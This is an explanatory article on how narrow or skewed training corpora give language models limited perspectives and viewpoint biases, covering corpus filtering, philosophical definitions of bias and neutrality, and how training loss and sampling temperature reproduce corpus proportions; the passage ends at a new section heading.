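# Limited perspective and viewpoint bias in language models trained on narrow text

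## What a model learns from its text, and how that text can be narrow

A language model is a computer program that estimates what text is likely to come next, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large language models. A model learns to make these estimates from a corpus, the body of text on which developers train it. Only some people wrote that text, in particular places, times and languages, and for particular reasons. If the corpus lacks a fact, concept or viewpoint, the model will usually lack it too, which is a perspective limitation. A model may also show viewpoint bias, meaning that its answers consistently depart from a stated standard toward one viewpoint. Both problems can start in the corpus.

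### From corpus to assistant

Before training, software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A word averages roughly 1.25 tokens. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 230,000 tokens per volume in Harvard Library's scanned books.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Many repetitions of this produce a base model, which continues text in ways typical of its corpus. If it is given the opening of a sermon, for example, it continues the sermon. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and ratings of the model's answers.

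Pretraining uses far more text than post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models, used 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining and about 45 billion for post-training, a ratio of about 130 to one. Even so, the post-training text largely determines how the model answers a question.

### What a corpus represents

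Developers tend to describe their corpora loosely, for example as text from the internet. In *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2025) write, "Language models are models of varieties of language." In linguistics, a variety is a population of texts that share some external circumstance. This may be the social background of the people who produced them (dialect), the situation they produced them in (register) or the span of time (period). English is a variety, and so are twentieth-century Scottish novels by women. A corpus is a sample from some variety, and a model trained on the corpus models that variety, even if its developers don't know which variety it is or the sample represents it badly.

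The claim that every language model represents some variety of language is close to true by definition. Grieve and colleagues assign any collection of texts to the smallest variety that includes all of it, so no experiment could find a model that represents no variety. For a crawl of the whole public web, that variety may be too broad to be informative. The claim is more useful for diagnosing a gap between the variety developers meant to model and the one they collected. Suppose they want a model of American English but gather mostly the writing of educated, middle-class white people in coastal cities. They will have a model of those people's English, and Grieve and colleagues expect it to work less well for other Americans. They also expect a model trained only on American text to have trouble with *boot* and *underground* in their British senses.

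Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the narrowest case, models trained on one person's prose, in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*. They trained a separate small model from scratch on each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain, using 643,041 tokens (roughly half a million words) per model. They held back one book by each author and measured how well every model predicted it. In all ten repetitions, the model trained on a book's author predicted that book best. When the researchers left only the content words in the text, the models still reliably identified six of the eight authors. With only function words (*the*, *of*, *and*) they identified five, and with only parts of speech, three. So the models had learned subject matter as well as turns of phrase. The experiment tested only wording, and it doesn't show whether the Austen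 model would express Austen's opinions.

### Narrow corpora and skewed ones

A narrow corpus draws on a restricted range of times, places, languages, authors, genres or political positions. The Austen corpus is restricted by author. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) restricted their corpus by period in *A Language Model from 1913*. To build a period model, one whose text stops at a chosen year, they gathered English text from 1700 to 1913 and tried to keep out anything later. They also describe an earlier model trained only on London texts from 1800 to 1875, which restricts place as well. SkyPile is restricted by language, and *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) lists it as about 233 million Chinese web pages, or about 150 billion tokens.

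A corpus can be narrow in genre without many people noticing. At least 30 large language models were trained on BookCorpus, a collection of free ebooks. According to the summary in *Bias By the Book*, Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent of Northwestern University found that the collection was almost entirely fiction and that romance novels made up 26.1 per cent of it. Only 7,185 of its supposed 11,038 books were unique.

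Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, show how text can be politically narrow by comparing parts of FineWeb, a large public corpus of cleaned English web pages. They drew five million sentences each from sites that mostly Democrats shared on Twitter, sites that mostly Republicans shared, and sites with a mixed following, then counted which words appeared together. Near *transgender*, the left-leaning sample often had *people*, *LGBTQ* and *rights*, while the right-leaning sample often had *children*, *women* and *school*. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained no model on these sentences, but models learn such word associations in pretraining. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that did learn from a restricted set of communities. The makers of this model, HateBERT, further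 trained an existing model on posts from Reddit forums banned for abusive content.

A large corpus can still be narrow. The one that Luo and colleagues built contains 54 billion tokens, perhaps forty billion words, but over 99 per cent of it comes from books: 97.68 per cent from Harvard Library's digitised collection and 1.69 per cent from the British Library. Parliamentary debates supply 0.36 per cent. Records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, where clerks took down the words of servants and pickpockets, supply 0.07 per cent. None of the ten sources is a newspaper archive. Most of the text dates from the nineteenth century, and Luo and colleagues call the corpus US- and UK-centric. Adding another million books from the same libraries would even out accidents of selection, but it would not widen the corpus much, because they would still contain very little by people who never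 wrote a book.

A skewed corpus contains many viewpoints, or many varieties of a language, in proportions far from those of some stated reference. For example, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms and counted them in six pretraining corpora. American forms were more common in all six. On a broader score that includes grammar and phrasing, 72 to 80 per cent of the text was classed as American. Across 21 public post-training datasets, 76 per cent of the 28.9 million matched forms were American. Although outnumbered, British English still accounts for a quarter of the spelling variants in C4, a widely used corpus of web pages, and that is plenty for a model to learn from.

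How skewed that is depends on the reference. Nayeem and Rafiei test against an even split. But the United States has about five times the population of the United Kingdom, so a reference based on their combined population would put American forms at about 83 per cent, and the corpora would lean slightly British. If the reference also includes India, Nigeria and the other countries where schools and courts adopted British conventions, the American lead looks excessive again. The shares of whole languages are easier to judge. English accounts for roughly 50 to 60 per cent of web content, but Nayeem and Rafiei cite shares of 92.65 per cent for the training text of OpenAI's GPT-3 and 89.7 per cent for that of Meta's Llama 2. Large amounts of state-controlled news can also skew a corpus.

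### The filters between people and corpus

Most of what people think never reaches a corpus, and some groups' thoughts are lost more than others', starting with those of people who don't write. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched a dozen open corpora for African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. In most of the corpora, their classifier found it in 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of documents. These shares are rough, because native speakers who checked a sample of the classifier's picks from C4 saw no features of the variety in more than half of them.

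The text that does get in often represents the variety poorly. Transcripts of ordinary conversation are rare online, so web corpora capture the variety where people have typed it out. In the filtered version of C4, about 12 per cent of the documents the classifier picked overlap substantially with hip hop lyrics. Of the texts in that corpus that showed features of the variety, the native speakers judged that about half were probably not produced by a native speaker. Some came from corporate marketing accounts.

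Place and language matter just as much. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) uses web addresses to label documents by language and region in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, which together hold 30.9 billion documents. It counts 1.33 billion documents in British English and 546 from Malawi in Chichewa, which has millions of speakers. Even a group with many documents may contain few voices. In 34 per cent of the language-and-region groups studied closely, more than half the documents come from one website. Only 25.6 per cent of all documents received a label, so a Malawian writing on a .com site may well go uncounted. This limitation probably also explains why British English is the largest group, ahead of American English.

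Publishers and librarians chose which older texts to print and keep, and some of those texts were later lost to fire, damp or disposal. Nobody can count the ones that vanished without a record. Harvard's scanning project covers what one American university chose to acquire and keep. Cargnelutti and colleagues report that about 60 per cent of its 1,075,899 volumes are dated between 1820 and 1920, and a further third have no usable date. The collection spans more than 250 languages, but English, German and French account for three quarters of the tokens. About 71,000 of the listed volumes could not be retrieved, possibly because some had never been scanned, and the researchers released the 983,004 that they took to be in the public domain. Copyright excluded little of this collection because so much of it was already old, but copyright is one reason why free book corpora contain so much nineteenth-century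 text.

Most pretraining corpora start from the Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that the archive leaves out pages that require a login, and with them much of social media. Site owners can also ask AI companies not to send crawlers, the programs that collect pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 news outlets and found that 34.2 per cent fully block the crawler that gathers training text for OpenAI. Among outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check scores high for factual reporting, 55.4 per cent block it, compared with 3.7 per cent of those it scores low.

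Over the same years, the share of FineWeb's tokens from sites with a strongly partisan audience rose, as one would expect, from 27.7 per cent in 2020 to 31.0 per cent in 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the rise, and the measure describes who shares a site, which is only a proxy for what the site publishes. Several large papers, including the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, also let OpenAI's crawlers in under licence and refuse others, so two companies crawling the same web can collect different news.

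The last step is cleaning, in which developers use automatic filters to remove duplicates, menus and spam from raw web text. These filters need a standard for good text, and that standard often comes from Wikipedia. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of CCNet, a corpus whose makers scored web pages with small language models trained on Wikipedia, a method that keeps pages resembling Wikipedia. Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters over web text and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. The share of African American Language falls to 0.0009 per cent in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that score as educational.

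Word lists are an even cruder way to filter text. Stranisci and colleagues studied sentences that at least one of four common filters had flagged. One filter, a list of sexual terms that also helped to clean C4, flagged 76.8 per cent of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender). Two student annotators read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those the filters flagged. The sample was designed to over-represent sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the rate of needless removal across the web may be lower.

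Cleaning does remove some of the text it should. The native speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues found more inappropriate and stereotyped text in C4 when its word list was not applied. But Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources affects how the variety appears in a corpus more than the filters do. Of the 16 filters, 11 were more likely to keep transcripts of real African American conversation than lyrics or tweets, but hardly any such transcripts are online for a crawler to find.

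## Limited perspective, bias and partiality are different things

Text missing from a training corpus can leave a model uninformed, slanted or both, and people tend to call all of this bias. The two problems need different responses because a user can often supply a missing fact in the question, but a slant may persist however many facts the user supplies. Some people instead use "bias" to mean partiality, the kind of favouritism a parent shows toward a child.

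### Three definitions

A perspective limitation is a gap that a model inherits from its corpus. Anyone with access to the corpus could in principle find it by searching the text, without querying the model. Viewpoint bias is a systematic departure from a stated reference standard toward one viewpoint, and it can be detected only by comparing the model's answers with that standard. Partiality means favouring one side because of an attachment to it or an interest in it. A mother who ranks her son's essay first is partial if she does so because she loves him.

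Limited perspective, bias and partiality can each occur without the others. A period model whose training text ends in 1913 has no information about penicillin, but this does not make it favour any side. A model whose corpus contains every argument about abortion may still favour one side in nearly all its answers. A judge who favours a friend in a single case shows partiality, but not yet a pattern of bias.

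Ignorance is broader than perspective limitation. A model can fail to learn something its corpus contained, perhaps because only one document in a billion mentioned it. But a perspective limitation, unlike ordinary ignorance, can leave a model without the concepts it needs to understand a question. Someone who doesn't know the population of Norway still understands the question, whereas a model trained on text from before 1914 has no concept of a website.

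An error is one wrong answer. Random errors tend to cancel out over many questions, but a bias does not. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce bias in language models, defines bias as a structured and repeatable deviation of a model's outputs from a reference distribution, for some set of inputs. It describes the reference as "intended, justified, or normatively fair responses", but these are three different references, since a developer can intend answers that are neither justified nor fair.

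Prejudice is a judgement that someone forms without looking at the evidence, or keeps in spite of it. In *Objectivity and Position* (1992), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gives the example of an honest racist, who sincerely believes that members of some race have terrible defects of character but has never tried to observe whether they do. Such a person may have nothing to gain from the belief, so prejudice doesn't require partiality. A model's answers can reproduce a prejudice that was common in its corpus. The term viewpoint bias covers that pattern, however it arose.

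### Bias as departure from a standard

The definition of viewpoint bias adapts one from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who argues in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) that bias typically involves a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. The word comes from lawn bowls, according to an extract from the book in Princeton Alumni Weekly. Makers weighted one side of each ball so that it curved. Kelly's account covers objects as well as people. A loaded coin departs from even chances, and a referee who favours one team departs from the norm of impartiality.

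Kelly's account of bias as systematic departure from a norm is a little too wide for language models. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson 2024) gives the example of a person who always mispronounces *Gödel* as *girdle*. That person departs systematically from a norm, but nobody would call them biased. A review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a basketball referee who always penalises the attacker when the defender was at fault, and does so equally often for both teams. The reviewer concludes, surely rightly, that this referee is incompetent and not biased. Kelly replies to such cases that he is sharpening the concept of bias and may depart from ordinary usage at the margins. But the difficulty disappears if the departure must also favour one viewpoint. By that test, a model shows viewpoint bias if it always settles doubtful questions in favour of the same party, but not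 if it always makes the same error in long division.

Johnson defends a rival account, in which bias is not bad in itself. Evidence on its own always leaves several conclusions open, so any learner needs assumptions that favour some of them. For example, the human visual system assumes that light comes from above, so a shaded circle on a flat page looks like a bump or a hollow. Machine learning researchers call such assumptions inductive bias, and without them a program could not generalise from its examples. In this sense every language model has to be biased. Kelly also allows a use of the word that carries no blame, as when a coin is called biased, though Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing one. Viewpoint bias can be defined without settling this dispute, as a departure from a standard. Whether the departure is a fault depends on whether the model ought to have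 met that standard.

Kelly's account also helps to explain why people disagree so stubbornly about who is biased. People judge others by the norms they think are correct, then look inward and find that their own opinions fit those norms. Kelly observes that Thomas Jefferson, who praised George Washington's unbiased judgement, could not see some of Washington's biases because he shared them.

### Biased compared with what

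The claim that a model is biased has no definite meaning unless the writer specifies the standard of comparison. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) write in *From Bias to Positionality* that the word always implies an unstated "relative to". They cite a survey by Ghosh and Wilson in which 82 per cent of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) lists things that researchers have called bias, including statistical error, unequal representation, stereotypes and political disagreement, which don't all have the same cause or remedy.

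Most claims about a model's viewpoint are based on one of three standards: the truth, the opinions of a population, or equal treatment of the sides. The same answer can be judged differently under each. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether human activity is the main cause of global warming since 1950. The chatbot gives seven sentences of evidence that it is and three sentences of evidence for natural causes, and draws no conclusion. Suppose also that 70 per cent of adults in the user's country think human activity is the main cause. Counting sentences is a crude measure, but it is adequate for this example.

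The answer leans toward the doubters when compared with the truth, because human activity caused nearly all of that warming and three sentences suggest otherwise. It doesn't lean at all when compared with the national population, which also divides seven to three. It leans toward the scientific consensus when compared with equal treatment, because the consensus gets more than twice the space. One answer cannot establish a pattern, but if the chatbot gave hundreds like it, one researcher could accurately report a lean toward the doubters, another a lean toward the consensus and a third no lean.

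Truth works as a standard only where a question has a known answer. Facts can narrow a dispute over whether to raise income tax, for example, but they can't settle it. If the standard is people's opinions, the result depends on who was polled and when, and those opinions may also be wrong. Neuman points out that a population might strongly support a discriminatory policy, and that critics could then accuse a model of failing to represent human values because it resists that prejudice.

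Whether a model treats sides equally depends on which sides count and who decides what is equal. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write passages for and against positions on fourteen political topics, in sixteen languages. A language model acting as judge then decided whether each matched pair of requests had received equal help. It found unequal help in 14.5 per cent of 12,318 pairs. The failures were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change, and they ran in the same direction in all eleven models. When three judges from different developers graded the same pairs, however, the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9 to 97.2 per cent, depending on the judge.

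A language model judging neutrality still applies a standard when its instructions don't state one. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used language models to rate the neutrality of articles in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI model Grok. Because neutrality has many interpretations, the researchers included a definition based on Wikipedia's policy in the instructions. When they repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles without the definition, 86.25 per cent of the ratings stayed exactly the same, and only about 4 per cent switched between positive and negative. The models presumably used a standard from their training, which may well resemble Wikipedia's.

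### Reasonable from one position and still false

Good reasoning can still lead to a false answer. Sen's lecture starts from the fact that what people observe depends on their position, which includes their knowledge and circumstances as well as their location. He developed these ideas further in the article "Positional Objectivity" (1993). An observation is positionally objective if other people in the same position could confirm it. For example, anyone on Earth can confirm that the moon looks small from here, and this doesn't conflict with what astronomers know about its mass. Trans-positional objectivity is more demanding because it requires combining observations from many positions, with some scrutiny of each, into a view that no longer depends on any one of them.

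Sen applies the idea to a bet. One person tosses a fair coin, sees that it has landed heads, and hides it under a palm. A second person, who cannot see the coin, has to choose what odds to accept. Even odds are right for anybody in that position, and someone who stakes ten to one on heads is foolish even though the coin landed heads.

If the description of a person's position can include any detail, any mistake can count as positionally objective. A terrified man who takes a rolled umbrella for a gun sees what anyone that terrified might see, so his mistake is positionally objective if the description includes his terror. Sen therefore asks what follows from a less detailed description. He considers a society that reserves certain skilled jobs for men, where many people believe that women lack the skills. Living in such a society does not make the belief positionally objective, because people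 can live there and consistently hold the opposite view.

A model's position is naturally described by its corpus. If a careful reader with no source but that text would also have had to give the model's false answer, limited perspective explains the error. If the text supported a different answer equally well, the explanation has to include something besides missing text, such as the proportions of the corpus or developers' choices in post-training.

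Kelly's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a related objection. People long ago fitted their beliefs to their evidence and concluded that the sun goes round the earth. The reviewer argues that they were wrong but not biased, and that Kelly is mistaken to treat truth as a norm that their beliefs violated. Much of this disagreement disappears once each side names its standard, because those beliefs departed from the truth but not from what the evidence supported.

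### Hard cases

Suppose that a model with a 1913 cutoff predicts no great European war in the next ten years. It lacks the events of 1914 and could not learn of them by reading its corpus more carefully. The forecast is wrong, but one wrong forecast is an error, not a bias. If the model had instead given war a one-in-five chance, the outbreak of war would not show that the estimate was unreasonable. Readers in 1913 did have warnings, such as Friedrich von Bernhardi's *Germany and the Next War*, which had appeared in English the year before. They also had Norman Angell's *The Great Illusion*, which argued that war between industrial powers could no longer be profitable. If the model sided with the optimists on every question about war, whatever the evidence in its corpus on each, it would show viewpoint bias relative to that evidence.

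Suppose the same model answers that women should not vote. Its ignorance of later events does not force this answer. New Zealand had let women vote since 1893, John Stuart Mill had argued for women's suffrage in the 1860s, and English writing of the period contains both sides of the debate. A careful reader could have reached either conclusion, so the answer fails Sen's test for positional objectivity. It departs from equal treatment and from present-day opinion in nearly any democracy. It may not depart from British opinion in 1913, which nobody polled. Whether it departs from the truth depends on whether moral questions have true answers. The model's perspective is limited here, since its corpus lacks a century of elections in which women voted across most of the world, but the corpus held enough to support the opposite answer. Some of the men who opposed women's suffrage had power to lose.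 The model has no such power, but its answers may still repeat conclusions that other people's interests produced.

A model trained only on one party's newspapers may happen to be right. Suppose the papers insisted for a year that a minister took bribes, the rival press denied it, and a court later convicted the minister on sound evidence. The model's answers about the affair match the truth, so they are unbiased by that standard. They are still biased by the standard of equal treatment, and the model's training text did not include the minister's defence. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) describes a similar case, in which someone polls a single city that happens to be perfectly representative of the United States, so a biased process produces an unbiased outcome. The newspaper model would probably have given the same answers if the minister had been innocent. A tester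 could not discover this from its correct answers and would need to ask questions on which the party was wrong.

A model trained only on chemistry papers has an extremely limited perspective, with almost no exposure to history, politics or humor. Its answers about abortion would probably be irrelevant and so favor neither side. It may still make systematic errors about chemistry. Chemists are more likely to publish successful reactions than failed ones, so the model would probably overestimate the chance that a new reaction will work. On Kelly's account, that is a bias. It becomes a viewpoint bias only if it favors one side of a dispute, as it might in a dispute over whether a pesticide breaks down safely in soil.

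A balanced corpus can produce bias too. Suppose half the documents on vaccines and autism say that vaccines cause autism, half say they do not, and the model's answers divide the same way. The corpus omits neither viewpoint, and the answers treat the two equally. But vaccines do not cause autism, so the answers depart systematically from the truth. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, warn of this "both-sidesism", in which a less credible view appears equally valid. They add that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a developer who insists on balance may have to include worse information. Neuman describes the opposite case, in which a model seems politically biased because it rejects a falsehood.

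### Whether any viewpoint is neutral

People who ask for a neutral model usually want equal treatment of the sides. Fisher and colleagues, who define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, argue that no model can fully achieve it. Their argument draws on earlier work in philosophy and political science and has roughly these steps:

1. Every answer on a political topic takes some position. Even the ideal of neutrality affirms particular values, such as tolerance and civility.
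2. There is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are a political position as well.
3. Silence is not neutral either, because inaction favours whichever side is already stronger.
4. Nobody can confirm that an answer is neutral. Its consequences are uncertain, and outsiders cannot fully know the intentions behind it.
5. Models learn from text and ratings that carry people's biases. Their output also varies at random, so a model that is neutral on average can lean on a given occasion.
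6. Therefore no model can be completely neutral.

Some of these steps are weaker than they look. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, but a referee can believe in the rules of football without favouring a team. Moderate views are a position, which is a good objection to a model that recommends them. The objection has less force against a model that describes the sides accurately and recommends nothing, although somebody still has to choose which sides to describe. Being unable to confirm neutrality is a reason to distrust anyone who claims it, but neutrality could still exist. A model that leans left today and right tomorrow, and is neutral on average, shows random error rather than bias.

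The point about silence is stronger, but it concerns only effects. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that the political philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought neutrality of effect impossible. A model that refuses every question about a strike may help the employer, even if its developers had no such aim and it refuses the employer's questions as readily as the union's.

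*Clash of Languages* provides some evidence about the midpoint. For each combination of model, language and topic, Amayuelas and colleagues collected ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten that the model wrote in response to a neutral request. They then placed the neutral passages on a line between the model's passages for and against. Differences connected with the language of the request accounted for 62 per cent of the systematic variation in that placement, and differences connected with the choice of model for 12 per cent. So two people who ask the same model for a neutral account, one in Greek and one in English, may get texts that lean differently. However, the systematic variation was only 12 per cent of all the variation, and most of the rest came from how each request was worded. Every model also received the same translated phrases, so the translations may explain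 part of the language effect. The experiment shows that current models have no stable midpoint, but it does not show that a stable midpoint is impossible.

Philosophers have argued for much longer about whether anyone can see the world from no position at all. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel asks how people can reconcile a detached view of the world with the view each has as a particular person in a particular place. He does not promise that anyone can reach a completely detached view. In his earlier lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979), he describes objectivity as a repeatable method in which a person steps back from a view and forms a new one that includes both the old view and its relation to the world.

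Physics developed in this way. People first recognised that things cause perceptions by acting on human bodies. They then saw that these things also act on one another when nobody is looking, so their real nature need not resemble their appearance. Finally, they tried to describe that nature without reference to how anything looks, feels or smells. Each step gives a more objective picture. But Nagel also holds that a detached standpoint is wrong for understanding some things, including points of view themselves.

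Sen quotes Nagel's definition of objectivity, by which one view is more objective than another if it relies less on the individual's makeup and position. Sen accepts this as a start but says "there can be no view from nowhere", only a view that people construct from many particular positions. He adds that a suitable combined view may not always exist, and may be ambiguous when it does.

Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality similarly. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it. A model could refuse a political question, offer related facts without answering, present all the reasonable views, or label its own answer as biased. A developer could make a system respond similarly to different kinds of user, give each user a system that shares their views, or publish a description of the system's bias.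 Finally, the public could have many models with different leanings.

All of these approaches have drawbacks. Refusing to answer may keep members of a minority from learning their rights. *Embracing Contradiction* describes a test of nine models on 7,314 political queries in which refusal scored 100 per cent for safety but poorly for usefulness. Presenting every reasonable view requires deciding which views are reasonable. Giving users a system that shares their views may be fair to them, but it doesn't balance the views each user reads.

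Measuring degrees of neutrality also requires a standard. If the chatbot in the global warming example gave each side five sentences, instead of seven to one and three to the other, it would move closer to equal treatment and further from both the truth and national opinion. Whether that makes it more neutral depends on the standard used. Once they name a standard, people can still judge which of two models, or two versions of one model, is closer to it.

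Neuman proposes a different kind of impartiality. A language model learns from the writing of many sorts of people and has no class, sex or nationality of its own, so it might offer a "view from everywhere". Neuman presents this as a hypothesis and gives reasons to doubt it. What a model learns has gaps, and a model that consistently invokes rights and inclusion may reflect one moral outlook, perhaps cosmopolitan liberalism. The hypothesis looks least promising for a model trained on a narrow corpus, such as one made up almost entirely of library books.

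Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that a model's output always reflects a particular position, shaped in turn by the corpus, post-training and the current conversation. They would rather describe that position than measure bias, an approach they borrow from feminist theories of knowledge. They object that the word *bias* presupposes an unbiased position. This is a fair criticism of anyone who calls a model biased without stating a standard. But saying that a model departs from a stated standard presupposes only that standard, which can be as specific as the opinions of Norwegian adults in 2020.

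## How skewed text turns into a skewed viewpoint

A model can acquire a slant that nobody intended, because pretraining teaches it to match its corpus, which may not be accurate, representative of a population's opinions or evenly split between sides. Later steps can then increase the slant, reduce it or spread it to other topics.

### Why a model copies the proportions of its corpus

During pretraining, a number called the loss measures how badly the model predicts each token. It is the logarithm of one divided by the probability the model gave the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit and a probability of one quarter gives a loss of two. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible.

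Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, split this average into two parts. Let p be the share of cases in which a given continuation follows in the text, and q the probability that the model gives to it. Because 1/q equals 1/p times p/q, the logarithms add up:

average of log(1/q) = average of log(1/p) + average of log(p/q)

The term with 1/p is the entropy, which measures how varied the text is. Changing the model cannot reduce it. The term with p/q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the proportions in the text. It is never negative, and is zero only when q equals p for every continuation. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the proportions exactly.

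Arora and Goyal use p for the probability that human writers in general would continue a text in a given way, and they treat the training corpus as a sample of that writing. *Scaling Efficient LLMs* (2024) instead defines the probability of a sequence by how often it occurs in the training corpus. This definition is more useful here because training can use only the corpus. Under it, p over-represents any opinion that the corpus over-represents.

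Suppose 1,000 passages in a corpus discuss whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. 700 favour the charge and 300 oppose it, and nothing earlier in each passage indicates which view is coming. A model that gives the favourable view a 70 per cent probability has an average loss of 0.88 bits, which equals the entropy of the split. A model that gives each view 50 per cent has a loss of 1.00 bits, and one that gives the favourable view 90 per cent has a loss of 1.10 bits. Training would push both of these models toward 70 per cent, so pretraining here penalises treating the views evenly as well as exaggerating the majority view.

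A bigger model trained on more text of the same kind will tend to match that text's proportions more closely, including the skewed ones. Arora and Goyal quote a formula for the Chinchilla family of models, in which the loss has a fixed floor plus two terms that shrink as the model and its corpus grow. If both grow tenfold, the part above the floor falls by about half. No real model reaches the floor, though, and a model also generalises from one topic to another, so its probability for any one question may differ from a simple count of passages.

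The training loss is calculated over text, regardless of how many people wrote it. If a corpus contains 40 newspaper reprints of one press release and 10 independent articles of similar length that disagree with it, the release makes up 80 per cent of those passages. Deleting exact duplicates would cut its share to one passage in eleven, or about 9 per cent. But editors often reword a release before they print it, and a filter for identical text would miss those versions.

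Reworded copies of a text can influence a model as much as exact ones. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), researchers took the finished Olmo 3 model and trained it further on a small set of copied test questions. On a reasoning test called MuSR, reworded and exact copies raised the model's score by statistically equivalent amounts. Exact wording did matter on a set of programming problems, where a model trained on exact copies scored 15 percentage points higher on the copied problems than on the others. The study measured correct answers, not opinions, but it suggests that deleting identical copies of a syndicated story would leave much of its influence in place.

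### From proportions to answers

A model produces only probabilities, and a separate procedure chooses a token from them. The simplest method is to draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. With this method, a base model that had learned the 70:30 split would favour the congestion charge in about 70 per cent of its answers on the subject.

Most chatbots let developers adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, so in the example 0.7 becomes 0.49 and 0.3 becomes 0.09, which rescale to about 84 and 16 per cent. A temperature of 2 has the opposite effect, reducing 70 per cent to about 60. Some users instead have the software always choose the likelier answer, often to get the same result every time. The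 model then favours the charge in every answer, and would do so even if only 51 per cent of the passages favoured it.

A researcher who takes one answer per question at the lowest temperature may find what looks like a unanimous opinion when the model's probabilities are nearly equal. The researcher could detect this by sampling each question repeatedly at a higher temperature or by checking the probabilities directly.

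A real answer consists of many tokens, rather than the single choice between two views in the example. The software applies the temperature to each token in turn, which can favour whichever side uses more uniform wording. Suppose that supporters of the charge use seven different openings, each found in 10 per cent of all passages, while opponents open the other 30 per cent with the same slogan. If the software always picks the likeliest opening, the model repeats the slogan every time, although 70 per cent of the passages disagree with it. Even at a temperature of 0.5, the slogan opens 56 per cent of answers. A campaign that places one text in many papers can therefore gain from both its larger share of the corpus and its uniform wording.

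### What the corpus leaves out

A corpus contains no record of the text missing from it. Training computes the loss only on text in the corpus, so a model gets no penalty for being unable to predict text that nobody collected.

Suppose a filter deletes all 300 passages against the congestion charge. The entropy on this question falls from 0.88 bits to zero, and training pushes the model's probability of expressing the favourable view toward 100 per cent. The model's loss falls, so it appears to have improved. Developers usually check a model on text held back from the same corpus, which has the same gap. A low loss can therefore mean either that the model is good or that its corpus lacks variety.

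A model's probabilities also have to add up to one, so it must spread probability over some continuations even when its corpus never covers a question. It does this based on whatever passages resemble the question. The continuation could be an admission of ignorance, but a base model will produce one only about as often as writers did in similar passages, and people who know nothing about a subject seldom write about it.

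*Lüshi-1840* (2026) tests how models fill such gaps by training them on classical Chinese text up to a chosen year, then testing them on courtesy names, the extra names that educated people used in pre-modern China. Each model ranked four courtesy names for a given person, so a blind guess would be right 25 per cent of the time. The main model was right for 82 per cent of people who had died before 1800. For people born in 1840 or later, whose courtesy names it should not have been able to learn, it was right 35 per cent of the time. A related model whose text ended in 1644 scored 33 per cent on people born after 1840.

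These models still did better than chance because a courtesy name is usually related in meaning to the person's given name, and some courtesy names are more common than others. The guesses were sensible, but a user who saw only the model's top-ranked choice could not tell whether it was based on these hints or on knowledge of the person.

A model that always fills gaps from the same material will tend to make the same kind of error. *Chronologic* (2026) tested how well models represent the past, partly by checking which of several answers a model assigned the highest probability. Models trained mainly on text from the late twentieth and twenty-first centuries sometimes did worse than random guessing. The answers were long enough for style to affect their probability, so a modern answer could score higher than the authentic one. Further training on period text significantly improved a small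 model, Qwen 2.5 7B. A shortage of old text had led to a consistent preference for modern answers, which is how a limited perspective can become a bias.

### How a question selects part of the corpus

A model estimates what follows a particular stretch of text, so its answer depends more on training passages that resemble the question than on the rest of its corpus. The question's language, spelling and tone all affect which passages those are.

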